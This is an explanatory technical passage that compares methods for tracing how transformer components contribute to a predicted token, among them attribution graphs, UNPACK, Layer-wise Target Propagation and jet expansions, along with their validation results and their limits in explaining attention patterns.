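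Ferrando and Voita checked the routes against the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The routes consisted mostly of heads that Wang and colleagues had already found, plus several that were active on nearly every prompt. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head was active on sentences with three different names. Building the routes for 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search that replaces activations.

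Another test used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 32. An earlier study had used "01" as the starting year in its comparison prompts. The routes hardly changed with "01", because the model still has to choose a larger number. With "00", the heads responsible for the comparison became less important. The results of replacement experiments therefore depend on the comparison prompt.

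Finding the known heads is only moderate evidence that the routes are right, because a larger graph is more likely to include those heads. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used both information flow routes and path patching. It found that the routes don't require matched pairs of prompts, but tend to include more generic components and produce larger circuits than path patching.

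### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is easier to trace. It is trained to reproduce the MLP outputs using *features*, learned units that ideally each respond to one recognisable concept. A feature takes its input from the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Only about a hundred features are active at each token position.

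To build an *attribution graph* for a prompt, they follow these steps:

1. Run the original model, and save its attention patterns, normalisation divisors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's version plus an error term, which is whatever the transcoder got wrong. Hold the error terms, attention patterns and divisors fixed.
3. Draw an edge from each embedding, active feature and error term to every later feature and logit that it affects. The edge's value is the source's activation multiplied by the combined weight of all the linear paths between the two. These paths can pass through heads but not through other features.
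4. Remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the logits.
5. Change selected features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

In the full graph, the incoming edges of an active feature add up to its input, so you can trace the feature back the same way you trace a logit. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one set of paths runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another runs from features for Michael Jordan to features that promote basketball. This resembles the separate subject and relation contributions that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia.

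The error terms make the outputs match exactly on the chosen prompt, whatever the transcoder's quality. Without them, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model gave the same top token as the original model on 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. Error terms also have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them. On an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the request's tokens were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.

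The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another were tested on 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn and measuring how much later features changed. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In a separate test, a feature's total influence over all paths predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge to the logit did. This is good evidence that tracing contributions back adds information about what the model depends on.

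The predictions are less reliable across many layers. One layer after a change, the traced model and the original responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero had too little effect on the output. Their experiments therefore confirm the direction of an effect better than its size.

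Training the transcoder takes the most compute. By one estimate, it takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, to train a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and 3,844 hours to train one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model.

### Tracing credit without training

UNPACK, a method from Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, needs no training and follows credit through MLP neurons and through the queries and keys of attention heads:

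1. Compute every component's contribution to the logit or logit difference. This is its starting credit.
2. Divide a head's credit among source positions and an MLP layer's credit among neurons, according to how much each supplied in the relevant direction.
3. Divide each neuron's credit among earlier components in proportion to what they added to its input.
4. For a head, send a third of the credit for each source position to the components that built the query, a third to those that built the key, and a third to those that built the value.
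5. Repeat until all remaining credit reaches the embeddings.

The method drops biases, so in the two-block example it assigns 1/3 of the second block's output to $y_0$ and 2/3 to $f_1$. The equal thirds are a convention, but the researchers report that their results are stable under other choices.

Dividing a neuron's credit among its inputs in proportion to their contributions is unstable when those contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs add 5 and −4 to a neuron, dividing by their sum would give them 5 and −4 times the neuron's credit. UNPACK prevents this by never dividing by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, which is 7.2 here. The inputs then receive 0.69 and −0.56 times the neuron's credit, for a net total of only 14%. As a result, the traced credit may no longer add up to the logit.

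The direction used in step 2 is also a problem, because the method uses the logit direction only for the first division, then switches to the direction of a layer's whole output. A source that supplied most of an output can therefore receive most of the credit, even if the part that affected the logit came from elsewhere.

In the first validation experiment, the researchers scored how strongly each component affects the inputs of later layers. They then removed the component's output from the input of either the later attention layers or the later MLP layers. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the scores had within-layer rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the resulting rise in perplexity (a measure of prediction error). This supports the scores for individual links, but not the recursive division of credit, which these scores don't use.

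The test on the indirect-object circuit does use it. The researchers started the recursion from heads in the known circuit on 100 prompts and ranked the earlier heads by the credit they received:

| Known link | Route | How often the method found it | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Query | 100% | 1 |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 95% | 1 |
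| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 96% | 2 |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | Key | 98% | 3 |

The method also distinguished between the query and key routes. When it followed the name movers' keys instead of their queries, it found the S-inhibition heads only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10.

These rankings leave out layer 0, whose components received high credit on every prompt. On control sentences without a repeated name, the known heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, but layer 0 barely changed. High traced credit can therefore come from something the model does on all text. Detecting this requires a suitable control prompt, which isn't always available.

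### Passing the target backwards

You can also trace a logit by passing the unembedding vector back through the network. This gives a vector at each layer called the *effective target*. Its dot product with a component's output is the component's direct contribution plus its estimated effect through later layers. In the two-block example with the ReLU held active, the effective target before the second block is 2. The first block outputs 2, so its estimated total contribution is 4, with 2 coming directly and 2 through the second block.

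*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) follows contributions back through earlier layers to score all components with one forward and one backward pass. For a gated MLP, the method follows both factors of the product, with weights that sum to one. It does the same for a head's queries, keys and values, but approximates the softmax, so the scores no longer add up exactly to the logit.

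Scores for components at different depths also overlap. In the two-block example, $y_0$ scores 6 and $f_1$ scores 4, but the output of $f_1$ comes entirely from $y_0$, so a single percentage breakdown can't include both scores.

To test the scores for input tokens, Jantsch and colleagues kept or removed the highest-ranked tokens and measured the probability of the right answer. On factual prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their method had a combined score of 28.09, compared with 8.56 for random rankings and −4.27 for information flow routes. On reading-comprehension questions, averaging the attention weights scored 72.40, almost as high as their method's 74.78.

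Information flow routes may not score as poorly on other models or tests. In a similar test on GPT-2 small, Chen, Plaat and van Stein found that information flow routes scored 0.084, almost the same as UNPACK's 0.085.

### Jet expansions

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, approximate whole blocks. If a block $f$ receives $a + b$, they write

$$f(a+b) = w_1\, J_a^k f + w_2\, J_b^k f + \text{remainder}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

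where $J_a^k f$ is the Taylor approximation of order $k$ around $a$, evaluated at $a + b$. At order zero it is simply $f(a)$. Expanding every block in this way gives $2^n$ paths for $n$ blocks, plus a remainder.

In the two-block example, the second block outputs zero when given either 1 or 2 alone. An order-zero expansion therefore assigns zero to both parts and puts the block's entire output of 1 into the remainder. A higher-order expansion can still leave a remainder, because the expansion point may be far from the block's actual input.

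Chen, Xu and colleagues describe the expansion as rewriting the model rather than approximating it. The equation is exact if you include the remainder, but the paths explain the output well only when the remainder is small. They report cases where the paths' logits point in nearly the same direction as the model's. For a given input, you can choose the weights that minimise the remainder.

The logit lens is a special case of this method, an order-zero expansion of the final normalisation and unembedding around the stream at one layer. The expansion can also work without prompts. For example, evaluating a path from a single token to the logits for every token in the vocabulary gives the bigram statistics stored in that path.

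### Choosing what to keep

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but you don't always have to list them. When several paths meet at a component, you can add up their credit and pass on the total. UNPACK does this to compute the credit of input tokens exactly, under its own rules. To list individual paths, it has to drop any credit smaller than 0.001.

Attribution graphs use a similar shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. If the matrix $A$ holds these scaled edges, the total influence over all paths is

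$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

One matrix inversion therefore gives the sum over every path. Even so, the graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, far too many to read. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. They call these thresholds arbitrary. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, changing the node threshold gave these results:

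| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and embeddings still in the graph, rather than from error terms or removed nodes. Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 makes it much easier to read but leaves out a large part of the explanation.

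Pruning can also remove many small effects that add up to a large one. With a threshold of 0.04, the information flow routes method would drop twenty vectors with an importance of 0.03 each, which together account for 60% of the stream. Because the method prunes one step at a time, it would also drop everything that reaches the stream only through those vectors. Repeating the analysis with a lower threshold would show whether the main routes change.

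The choice of features also affects readability. In the 18-layer model, the average path length was 2.3 with cross-layer features and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which became a group of layer-1 features in the cross-layer graph. The shorter graph is easier to follow, but it can hide steps in the original model's computation.

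### How the attention patterns formed

The methods differ most in whether they try to explain why a head attended where it did:

| Method | MLP layers | Attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | Left whole | Fixed and unexplained |
| Information flow routes | Left whole | Fixed and unexplained |
| Attribution graphs | Replaced with features and error terms | Fixed and unexplained |
| UNPACK | Neuron activations fixed, credit divided among inputs | Fixed, with credit passed through queries and keys |
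| Layer-wise Target Propagation | Factors of the gated product weighted | Effects of queries and keys approximated |
| Jet expansions | Approximated, with a remainder | Approximated as part of the block, with a remainder |

Ameisen and colleagues give an example where this matters, using the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt", which is the main step an induction head performs.

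The problem is worse when the task is mostly choosing where to attend. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" beside 1945 but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The researchers say that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

ALTI-Logit and information flow routes also don't show when one head changes where a later head attends. Information flow routes may still include the earlier head if it writes a large vector to a stream on the route, but the graph would show only that the vector was present, not that it changed a query or key.

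UNPACK can find the link between a previous-token head and an induction head's keys, but it decomposes attention scores rather than attention weights. A component that raises every position's score by the same amount does not change the weights, yet UNPACK can still count it as a contributor because it decomposes each position's score separately.

Layer-wise Target Propagation partly corrects for this by comparing the value at each position with the head's average, because raising one position's score changes the output only if its value differs from that average. The comparison is accurate for small changes, but removing an important component can cause a large one by moving most of a head's attention to another position.

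Jet expansions include the softmax in the block they approximate, but at order zero they calculate a separate attention pattern from each part of the stream. If one part supplies the query and another supplies the matching key, neither produces the match alone, so its effect goes into the remainder.

When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model to check their attribution graphs, they kept the attention patterns fixed, as they had in the graphs, so the experiments could miss the same effects. To find out whether a feature affects the output by changing where a head attends, you have to let the model recompute its attention patterns after you change the feature.
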